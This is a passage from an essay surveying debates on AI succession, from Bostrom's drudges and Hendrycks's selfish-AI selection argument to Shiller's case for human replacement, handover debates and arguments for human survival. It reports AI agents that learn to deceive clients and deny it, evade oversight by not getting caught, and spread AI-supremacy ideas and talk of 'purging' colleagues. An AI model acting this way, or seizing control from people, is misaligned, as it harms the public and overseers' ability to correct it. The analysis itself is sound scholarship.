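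Bostrom distinguishes two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose such a contest. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive undiminished while their share of the world shrank towards zero. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the drudges would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on caring how much of the universe is filled with good lives. Someone who only wants humanity to survive and do well might be content with 110 units in a million, if those units were large enough and nobody could take them away.

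### Changing who is fit

Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to stop drudges from arising. He thinks this would not work, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply, and preventing new types from appearing would require a society that never changed.

The other is to alter the environment so that eudaemonic agents become fit. In the example, a 2% tax on the drudges' growth would cut it from 10% to 9.8%, and the two shares would stay equal. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would help the weak, arguing that laws and institutions partly determine who is strong. He also doesn't want to eliminate the drudges, since unfeeling workers could be very useful to everyone else.

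Bostrom gives several reasons why a free market would not preserve eudaemonic agents on its own. Powerful drudges might steal from their neighbours or buy favourable laws. People who want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future might each leave the expense to others. Values could also drift, even with the tax in place. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand lost its taste for play each period and none regained it, the group's share after 5,000 periods would be less than 1% of its starting level.

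A single country could not keep up the tax for long, since untaxed rivals would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. He admits that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, and says that whether to promote one now is a separate question.

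### Can agents postpone their pleasures?

Agents might escape the pressure without any world order. An agent that loves music could work like a drudge, grow at 10% a period, and spend its fortune on music once it was secure. If every agent could do this, competition would no longer shape values, because music lovers and drudges would compete equally well and differ only in how they spent their wealth.

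For the plan to work, the agent's copies and successors must still care about music when the time comes. Checking this takes effort and may mean turning down a powerful new design that nobody fully understands. An agent that is happy for its successors to hold power whatever they value can skip the checks. If the checks reduce growth by 0.2 percentage points, the music lovers are back to growing at 9.8%. An agent's values may therefore always affect how well it competes.

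Selection also works against agents that take no care over their successors, because they will soon have none that resemble them. It might therefore favour a moderate amount of care. It need not push every lineage towards the same values. Agents compete mostly with one another, so several mixtures of values could be stable, and early choices could have lasting effects. Even a singleton might not end selection, since its departments and subsystems would go on competing for influence.

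The strength of this argument depends on how many resources checking takes, and minds that can inspect their own code could need almost none. Bostrom expects error correction to make copying almost perfect. He is much less sure that anyone could predict how a mind will change as it learns and acquires new abilities, and checking those changes would take the most resources.

### Pure replicators and the fitness criterion

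Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a consciousness researcher, calls the winners of such a contest "pure replicators". The programme entry for his talk, Burning Man's *Andrés Gómez Emilsson-Consciousness vs Replicators* (2018), defines them as beings that use all their resources to replicate, without regard for others' wellbeing or, if they are conscious, their own. The definition covers both Bostrom's unfeeling modules and his miserable workers. In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) sets pure replicators against consciousness and thinks it is not too late to prevent them from taking over.

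His blog, Qualia Computing (2017), bases this picture on assumptions that he says make sense only together, including that consciousness is real and that the pleasantness of an experience depends on its structure. But pure replicators are a problem for the fitness criterion even if these assumptions are wrong.

If pure replicators turned out to be the fittest possible agents, the fitness criterion would imply that a galaxy full of them is the best possible galaxy, and that the death of the last happy person is progress if it makes room for another replicator.

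They could accept this. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal, which would show that the germs were fitter but not that their victory was good. A consistent believer in fitness has to say that their victory was good, at least if nothing fitter would otherwise have spread. As with Huxley's lichens, this view isn't contradictory, but it gives everyone else a reason to reject fitness as the criterion.

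Defenders of the fitness criterion could also deny that pure replicators would win, as Verdon does when he claims that unconscious intelligences would lose to conscious ones. If he is right, that rules out only Bostrom's first scenario. The drudges in the second are already conscious, so a defender would also have to show that agents who enjoy their lives outcompete agents who don't. This reply is also only a prediction that the bad case won't arise, and if it did arise, it would still be acceptable by the fitness criterion.

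The remaining reply is to add a condition, so that spreading fitter agents is good provided they are conscious. Suppose a world of unfeeling agents grows 10% a period and a world of conscious ones grows 9.8%. The original criterion favours the first world but the amended one favours the second, so consciousness now outweighs fitness. Conscious agents in constant misery would also meet the condition, so the defender would probably add that their lives must be worth living. Fitness then matters only when choosing between worlds that are already good enough in other ways. That may be a sensible view, but it is no longer the fitness criterion, which allows no such conditions.

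### Hendrycks on selfish AIs

Bostrom worried that the winners' lives might be worthless. Dan Hendrycks is more worried about what the winners would do to us. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

1. AI systems differ, some do better than others, and people copy the successful ones, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken attempts to steer the process.
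3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the special conditions that produce altruism are unlikely to hold between advanced AIs and humans.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for people.

Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about companies that give their AI agents rules. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may hardly ever break the law, but it has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law helps. Managers stop checking work that has been fine for months, and give their agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, perhaps producing many generations within minutes, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter. One responsible company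 cannot prevent this, because agents built by less responsible rivals would outcompete its own.

"Selfish" here describes how an AI behaves, not whether it feels anything. Selfish AIs could have wonderful lives, and Bostrom's unfeeling modules could be harmless to humans whose property was secure, so people could take either warning seriously and dismiss the other.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI development with animal breeding, think Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". The first step uses a minimal definition, which dog breeding also satisfies. The third step relies on the effects of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders who want gentle dogs can stop aggressive ones from having puppies.

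Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has become safer too, although its early critics expected companies to cut corners. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years and still changed animals in the directions they wanted. They also had accidents, such as when some varieties of potato turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

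An AI might behave well only because it knew that developers would discard it otherwise. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with this motive is already selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They are right about that, but, as they concede, the AI would be just as dangerous to people whatever made it selfish. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AIs for killing.

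### Which conditions decide between them

Both sides agree that AIs reproducing without supervision would be dangerous. They disagree about how much control people will keep over the copying, and whether that control would be enough.

Human selection would be enough only if the people choosing could see the trait they cared about. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but a customer may not notice that an AI accountant hides money illegally, especially if it succeeds partly by hiding things well.

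It also matters who suffers the harm. Airline passengers die in crashes, so they prefer safe airlines. But a company whose AI breaks the law without getting caught may profit while strangers are harmed, which gives it good reason to buy another copy. The comparison with aviation is therefore reassuring where bad behaviour harms the buyers. Otherwise, somebody has to enforce rules on all the competitors, and Hendrycks recommends institutions of this kind.

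Boudry and Friederich think that if people lost control, highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution rather than rely on blind trial and error. Planning might spare the AIs some waste, but it would protect humans only if the planners cared about them. The planners would also need successors who stuck to the plan, and the effort of ensuring that could bring competition back.

In 2026 the dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of evolvable AI and Boudry replied that it is not yet a Darwinian threat. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues criticize such arguments as mostly abstract and report an experiment instead.

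### Selection among AI agents in the laboratory

Their populations each contained twenty agents that did sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, an agent earned 100 units for every answer but lost 500 if the answer was wrong. In another, it earned 100 units whether it was right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token, or word fragment, that it wrote. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared. To replace them, a language model rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third group, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds, and recorded these averages:

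| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

A model that writes out its working usually gets more sums right, so selecting against long answers in the second market also meant selecting against correct ones, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. By the end, the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have been scheming, because they knew nothing about the payments and received no feedback.

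The random group was needed because rewriting alone could have changed the instructions. Its rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting may lead to more elaborate instructions. For this reason, Pilgrim and colleagues credit selection with only three of the four changes in the two markets, excluding the longer answers in the market where errors were fined.

Both sides of the domestication dispute can use these results. A market that punished mistakes produced careful agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But a rule meant only to save money ruined a quality nobody had thought to protect. Real customers would abandon an accountant who got nine sums in ten wrong if they checked the sums, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people can't or don't check the work.

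Linked traits matter in Bostrom's scenarios too. If enjoyment accompanied ability, selection for able workers would preserve it without anyone intending to, but charging for time would remove enjoyment if it mainly accompanied wasted time.

A laboratory population can show that particular conditions are enough to produce an effect, but not how common those conditions are elsewhere. In this experiment the researchers wrote the rules for copying, so the agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and we can't infer from the results whether people will keep that control over commercial systems. Bostrom's first scenario also remains untested, because accuracy and length don't indicate whether an agent feels anything.

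Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) began with equal numbers of three types of agent. One type was told to maximise its payoffs, another to do so cooperatively and the third to do so deceptively. The agents wrote programs to play games for them, and types that earned more than average became more common. The cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple strategies of returning like for like work well. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. The outcome also depends on the language model. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, cooperation increased over the generations among agents built on one model but decreased among those built on another.

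*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern among agents that bid against one another for contracts and revised their own strategies after each contest. Across 50 scenarios, they drifted towards deceiving clients even where honest bids could still succeed, and some came to deny that they were being dishonest. This shows what agents can learn through competition, but the study didn't test the effect of selection on a population, because nobody removed the losers and copied the winners.

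### Ideas that spread between agents

Ideas can also replicate. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. The team, which included researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used repeated rounds of variation and selection to find ideas that spread well. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, but others favoured the dominance of one country, or of AI over humans.

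In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them started with the idea of AI supremacy. The idea spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those built on GPT-5.4 or two of Anthropic's own models. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. Agents that adopted AI supremacy sometimes abandoned their work and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not converted, but seriously harmful actions were rare.

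In the other setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Here the researchers also tested ideas that included a specific instruction, such as to create a file containing an advertisement. The first agent passed these on in 61% of its meetings, and later carriers did so in about half of theirs. At a rate of one half, an idea will tend to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than two others.

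A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents talked infected ones out of the idea. The same idea could therefore be very fit or unfit depending on whether agents had been warned. The ideas also failed to spread by messages alone in a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that such ideas had spread much on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They conclude that the danger is real but currently limited. They tested brief interactions in artificial settings, so agents that work together for months might behave differently.

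In some chains, the idea kept spreading at the same rate while its content faded. One message began as a call for AI rights and ended as an invitation to treat the next mind as real. Another began with the importance of American technology and ended with the importance of the operating system the agents were using. Each agent had retold the message in its own words and mixed it with the instructions it already had. Other versions kept most of their content over ten meetings. But someone who had started the first chain because they cared about AI rights would have had little reason to be pleased that its final message was still spreading.

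## Succession judged by the successor's worth: Faggella, Shiller and others

Some successionists dread a galaxy of pure replicators as much as Bostrom does. They judge a successor by what it would be like, and would give up humanity's place only to one that deserved it. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such a being a "worthy successor", meaning an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future path of life.

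Faggella has interviewed nearly 1,000 leaders of the AI industry, according to Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. In *Joscha Bach*, a podcast episode named after its guest, Faggella says his show's purpose is to ask leaders in technology, policy and research "what's after man".

### Faggella's flame

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it for Vox in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, adds that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called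 him brave, and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Samuel concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. The guest list is only modest evidence for that, because people also go to hear ideas they reject, as Carson did. But the organisers let her quote only the keynote speakers by name, which suggests that some guests held views they would not defend in public.

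In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. He said consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. He thinks people who insist on preserving the human species in its current form are tying morality to a set of chromosomes. Google co-founder Larry Page made a similar complaint in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of speciesism for not wanting digital minds to take over.

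But a torch can light another torch without going out, so Faggella's comparison gives people a reason to create conscious AIs but not to disappear afterwards. To argue that people should disappear, he would have to add that humans and AIs can't both flourish, perhaps because they need the same resources. The comparison also makes people sound like mere holders of something valuable, even though being replaced matters a great deal to a person and not at all to a torch.

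Faggella cares about power as well as consciousness. He uses the word "potentia" for the powers that help a living thing persist. This is close to Bouchard's measure of fitness, which is how likely a lineage is to last.

How close Faggella's view is to judging successors by fitness depends on why he values potentia. If a successor needs potentia only to keep the flame alight, a machine with vast powers and no experiences would not be a worthy successor at all. If potentia is good in itself, that machine would be at least partly worthy, and Faggella's view would have the same problems as the fitness criterion. His talk in New York supports the first reading, because he wanted to see experience spread.

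On that reading, he should prefer a wise and blissful successor that would last ten thousand years to an unfeeling one that would last a billion, and then try to make the blissful one hardier.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller supplies the claim about resources that Faggella's comparison needs. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows:

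1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human weaknesses and vices.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans, while using fewer resources.
4. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains humans could sustain more and better artificial lives instead.
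5. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost would be comparatively low.
7. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, people should bring about humanity's extinction and devote its resources to them.

Shiller imagines replacement happening without killing or coercion. Each generation might have fewer children than the last, or one generation might raise artificial children instead of human ones. He claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do it, and accepts that a right to reproductive freedom may allow them to have human children anyway. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should replace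 all other animals, because life in the wild contains so much suffering.

Step 5 is the main moral premise. Shiller defends it by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that we should not take a small gain for ourselves when it means much worse lives for future generations. Suppose a government burns cheap fuel for a century and leaves the world much hotter. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born afterwards would not have existed without it. They can't complain that it made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. Yet most of us think the policy was wrong, apparently because it led to worse lives than other people would have had. Shiller infers that we have a similar reason to choose policies that lead to better lives.

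Shiller's other defence is that nearly every major policy will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must have some weight, but not that they must have as much as harms. Someone could count each harm twice and still approve of many policies. But counting harms twice would not be enough to defeat his argument, because he thinks the benefits of replacement would be enormous.

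### Objections to Shiller

Shiller replies to three objections, one of which is that imperfection gives human lives depth. He answers that engineers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, even gambling problems or repeated failures in love. He adds that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Improved humans would still need food and land. This reply depends on his forecast about engineering, which step 2 assumes is right.

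The last objection is that the world is better for having humans in it, as it is for having pandas and blue whales. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans. He then concedes that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

That concession matters more than he suggests. In a hypothetical case, the Earth can support either 10 billion humans with 60 units of wellbeing each or 40 billion artificial creatures with 90 each. The last column gives total wellbeing in billions of units.

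| | Humans | Artificial creatures | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion | 0 | 600 |
| 1% of resources for humans | 100 million | 39.6 billion | 3,570 |
| Artificial creatures only | 0 | 40 billion | 3,600 |

Keeping 100 million humans reduces the total by less than 1%. So if humanity's survival has any value that this total leaves out, that value probably outweighs the loss. Shiller's argument supports a world with many artificial creatures much more strongly than it supports a world without humans.

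Step 6 is also hard to reconcile with Shiller's respect for people's choices. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. The philosopher John Danaher offers some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. But human grandchildren would also provide that continuity, and many people want them very much. If those people remain free to have children, a few thousand determined families could keep humanity going indefinitely. Extinction is therefore compatible with that freedom only if nearly everyone comes to agree with Shiller.

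Other critics would reject an earlier step of the argument. A sceptic about machine consciousness would reject step 1. Hendrycks would reject step 2, because he expects competition to shape advanced AIs more than their designers' good intentions do. Nina Panickssery could accept both and still reject step 5, at least where it implies that she should prefer better-off strangers to her own kind. Shiller regards favouring one's own kind as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race.

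People who think that humans are irreplaceable need to say what a perfect artificial creature would lack. Shiller considers naturalness as an answer, but replies that it is arbitrary to make it a chief virtue. More generally, once a critic names the quality that makes human lives valuable, engineers may be able to build something with more of it. A critic can avoid this problem by pointing to a relationship instead of a quality. A couple might refuse to swap their wedding rings for ones with more gold, because they value the rings for their connection to the marriage.

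Shiller says that readers can treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes its premises by showing that they lead to an absurd conclusion. Readers who find the conclusion absurd have to decide which premise to give up.

### Worth and fitness come apart

Shiller's argument is almost the reverse of the argument from fitness. He thinks human lives go badly in many ways because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. His examples include aggression and prejudice, and he wants designers to remove such traits.

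Shiller's successors might therefore be unfit. He hopes they will be caring, loyal and respectful, but those qualities could handicap them in competition with ruthless rivals, as enjoyment handicapped Bostrom's eudaemonic agents. They could be safe from this if nobody built any rivals, but their values might still drift.

Shiller says the case for replacement is stronger if utopia would last, since every later generation would benefit. Anyone who cares about a successor's worth therefore also has to care about its fitness, as a means of preserving that worth.

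### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Shiller assumes that people will choose what their successors are like. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has considered the case where they can't, and asked which *unaligned* AIs we should still be glad to see flourish. He calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want.

Under his demanding test, an AI is a good successor if we should prefer giving it control of the world over taking a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a future under a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

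Christiano thinks people often confuse the question of whether an AI is a moral patient, which we ought to treat well, with the question of whether we should be happy with what it would do with the universe. A conscious AI might suffer if we mistreated it, and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. We can have a duty to treat such an AI kindly without being obliged to let it take over the galaxy.

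He also doubts that our sympathy is a good guide. He thinks comparing AIs to companies would be just as accurate as the optimists' comparison to children. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space in pursuit of some distorted version of profit, rather than our children's strange new art. A company could also train such a system to seem lovable, perhaps more so than any human, which would make people who warned against it look like monsters.

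Christiano thinks that minds other than humans and aligned AIs could be good successors. He imagines simulating the Earth repeatedly until evolution produces another civilisation, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would live in computers, but they would have evolved much as we did. He calls his full argument about this "completely insane", and nobody could build an AI that way. But the example shows that he has no objection to silicon and judges a possible successor by evidence about what it would value.

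The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that many people imagine unaligned AIs too narrowly, as "paperclip maximisers" that turn everything they can reach into paperclips. The essay relies partly on a Twitter poll to show that this picture is influential. The poll is weak evidence, but the essay's main point doesn't depend on it. An unaligned AI might be less likely than a human to be conscious, say 70% rather than 100%, but more conscious than a human if it is conscious. If its experiences counted for twice as much as ours, its expected value would be 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 times that of a human.

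That is possible, but we have no more evidence for doubling the value of an AI's experiences than for halving it. And unless it wanted good experiences, even a conscious AI would create them only by accident and would spend most of its resources on whatever it wanted instead.

Christiano was very unsure. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align them, and said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Because of this doubt, he preferred to build an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably good. People with an aligned AI could still decide later to create other kinds of mind, whereas they couldn't reverse a decision to hand over the universe.

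### Handing over decisions

Faggella's definition is about succession of control, so an AI could meet it while humans went on living. Someone could also accept his argument about the flame, which is about succession of existence, and still want humans to keep control.

The two kinds of succession also require different qualities. A good ruler needs wisdom and concern for others, or at least behaviour that reliably protects them, but it doesn't need to feel anything. A good replacement for humanity needs to have a life worth living, even though it might govern badly.

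In 2026, people in the industry argued about "handoverism", a name for plans to let AIs take charge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios journalist's report that AI executives increasingly oppose a view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz suspects that much of this opposition comes from OpenAI. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied that handover is the field's silent consensus. Boaz Barak, another researcher, thinks humans should stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them, but he concedes that this won't work on the current path.

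Someone who judges succession by worth could defend such a handover by arguing that people have often been wrong about morality, and that an AI able to reflect more carefully might correct our mistakes sooner. Slave owners would have done less harm if someone wiser had made their decisions. But an AI can share its moral insight as an adviser, without having the final say. If its reasoning is good, people can learn from it and change their minds.

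A supporter could answer that slave owners heard good arguments and ignored them. This is a fair reply, and it means keeping humans in charge has a moral downside. But it supports a handover only if we can tell a wiser AI from one that is merely more persuasive. We would have to make that judgement with the same moral sense whose faults were supposed to justify the handover.

Mowshowitz says that the alternatives to a handover he has seen are unstable or even worse, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all. That would give companies a reason to stop trying to build it, or to prepare for a handover if they won't stop, but it would not be a reason to think that the AIs would deserve their power.

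### Knowing whether a successor is conscious

If people mean to leave the world to AIs, they need to know whether those AIs have experiences. Shiller argues briefly that AIs could have them. Neurons control what people do, and engineers are getting better at making artificial parts that do what neurons do. If they eventually build creatures that act as we do because similar processes go on inside them, we will be under considerable pressure to believe that those creatures feel as we do. He points out that we reason in much the same way about other animals.

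This works best for machines that closely copy the brain. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of descriptions of love and pain, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A dog doesn't learn to yelp from human writing, and it shares ancestors and much of its nervous system with us. Christiano's lovable PepsiCo raises another problem, because its makers would profit from removing the signs that might make us doubt it.

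Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to think we may never know whether artificial minds exist, but he replies that we can still ask the moral question of what we should do if we did know. He is right in principle, though in practice people would have to decide without knowing, and they could not reverse a mistake.

Using the table's figures, if there is a 70% chance that the artificial creatures are conscious, replacing everyone has an expected total of 0.7 × 3,600, or 2,520, while keeping 100 million humans gives about 2,501. Someone who cares only about the expected total would choose complete replacement unless the chance of consciousness fell below one in six. They would therefore accept a risk of up to five in six that no conscious being, human or artificial, was left to enjoy the result. Keeping the humans removes that risk and, at a 70% chance of consciousness, lowers the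 expected total by less than 1%.

Uncertainty is also a problem for those who, like Carson, want AI to remain a tool, because if some AIs are moral patients, we may wrong them by making them serve us. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that once we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned systems threaten humanity. Making an AI safe may involve altering its desires, watching everything it does and shutting it down, which most people would think terrible to do to an innocent person.

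But the risk of mistreating AIs is a poor reason to let them replace us. Until we understand consciousness better, we could try to avoid building systems that might be moral patients. Nobody is harmed by not being created, and an AI that doesn't exist has no claim to take our place.

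## The case for keeping humanity in existence

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference is whether anyone outlives them. Opponents of AI succession disagree about why that matters. Some care about the harm extinction would do to people now alive, and some are loyal to their own kind. Others think humanity, or something only humans carry on, is valuable for its own sake.

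### Harm to people now alive

An AI takeover that killed everyone would be terrible on almost any moral view, whoever came afterwards. Some philosophers think extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, so the harm of the killing would be all that was wrong with it. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) calls these "equivalence views". "Further-loss views" add that something else is lost when nobody is left, while pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we disappeared.

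Contractualism leads naturally to an equivalence view. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People who are never born can't reject anything, so the only complaints about extinction come from people who exist. They can object to pain, to an early death, and to the distress of knowing that nobody will come after them.

This is the easiest case against succession to defend, because it requires no theory about the value of a species. It also covers both routes to extinction that Andrew Critch describes, since people die in each. But Derek Shiller proposes a gentler route, in which the last humans live in comfort and choose to have no children. If nobody suffers and nobody is forced or deceived, then under an equivalence view nothing is wrong with that, so anyone who still objects needs another reason.

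### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defends giving people special consideration simply because they are human. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains Williams's argument and defends it against its critics.

Williams starts by denying that the universe has a point of view, so he doesn't think our abilities are being "cheered on by the universe". In his view, things can be important to somebody, but nothing is important absolutely. Humans matter more to us than other creatures do, but not in any absolute sense. He rejects the common attempt to justify this preference by pointing to language or culture, because insects can do amazing things too, and we prize language and culture largely because we have them.

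Some philosophers would base moral status on a property such as rationality or the capacity to feel, rather than on being human. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, being human matters to us too. If they are "simply better", the philosopher is again assuming that the universe has preferences.

One can also defend such properties by imagining an impartial observer who takes on everyone's experiences. Williams answers that anyone who felt all the world's suffering would want to destroy the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu object that he counts only suffering. Their objection seems fair, because an observer who also felt every pleasure might want the planet to continue.

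Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are and conclude that the universe would improve without us. He suspects that philosophers who care only about qualities such as rationality would have to collaborate with them. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. If the aliens were AIs, they would resemble Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor".

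However, people can reject loyalty to humanity without taking the universe's point of view. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that a human can also judge from a human standpoint that "humans are not more important". Faggella, for example, cares more about consciousness than about who has it. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone like Faggella, beyond showing that such a person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's own. Williams therefore shows that loyalty to humanity is permissible without showing that it is required.

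Nina Panickssery opposes succession out of attachment to her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to successionists telling people to choose such a replacement and be happy about it. If human extinction were almost inevitable anyway, she would agree that a good successor was worth building.

Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference into her. A reader replied that biology had also given him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. He is right that an inborn preference can be bad, but his is bad because acting on it would hurt people, and wanting human grandchildren doesn't hurt anyone. The reader added that a world full of humans might leave no room for happy AIs. That would matter to someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but Panickssery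 would rather have human descendants.

### What later generations carry on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people depend on future generations more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile.

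Scheffler expects that many of our activities would then seem pointless. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to continue. He thinks people might also lose interest in art and scholarship, and perhaps even in everyday pleasures. Yet most of us pursue these things cheerfully even though we know we will die. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

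This is a problem for Shiller, who expects the last humans to lose comparatively little. They might be healthy and rich but have much less reason to do anything with their health and money.

Shiller could answer that AIs would carry on our projects, as John Danaher suggests when he recommends creating artificial offspring. This would work for some projects; a mathematician might be delighted for an AI to finish her proof. But a cancer treatment is useless to beings without cells, and someone who teaches children an endangered language usually hopes that families will speak it at home. Scheffler's argument also depends on a prediction about how people would feel. A generation that grew up regarding AIs as its heirs might feel differently, and his argument would then give it less reason to want human successors.

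### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for making sure humanity lasts. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. The other, which Frick prefers, is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to keep humanity going.

The happy lives that future people could live are a reason to keep humanity in existence, but they can easily become a reason for replacement, since AIs might live more happy lives than we could. Humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, works differently. Someone who values tigers for their own sake wants tigers to survive, but need not want as many as possible, and would not accept a larger number of lions instead.

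The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Mogensen notes that some philosophers apply this idea to humanity. If they are right, replacing humanity would not be justified just because its successor was better. These philosophers would still have to say how much better the successor would need to be. People may never have to choose between the two, because the universe is very large. One proposal would reserve everything within a billion light years for people with ordinary human aims and leave the rest to those with grander ones.

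Final value is a limited guide to policy. Tigers can survive in a reserve where wardens decide how many there are and where they can go. If AIs kept a few million humans in the same way, humanity would still exist, and Frick's appeal to final value would not explain what was wrong with that.

### Would a better forest be better?

One opponent of succession uses a parable to argue for preserving what we have. A man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers him plastic plants that are greener than real plants and drones that are more birdlike than real birds. The man says he likes how real plants grow, smell and rustle in the wind, and he likes that insects live in them. The successionist promises more of all these things and calls the man's attachment to real forests backward.

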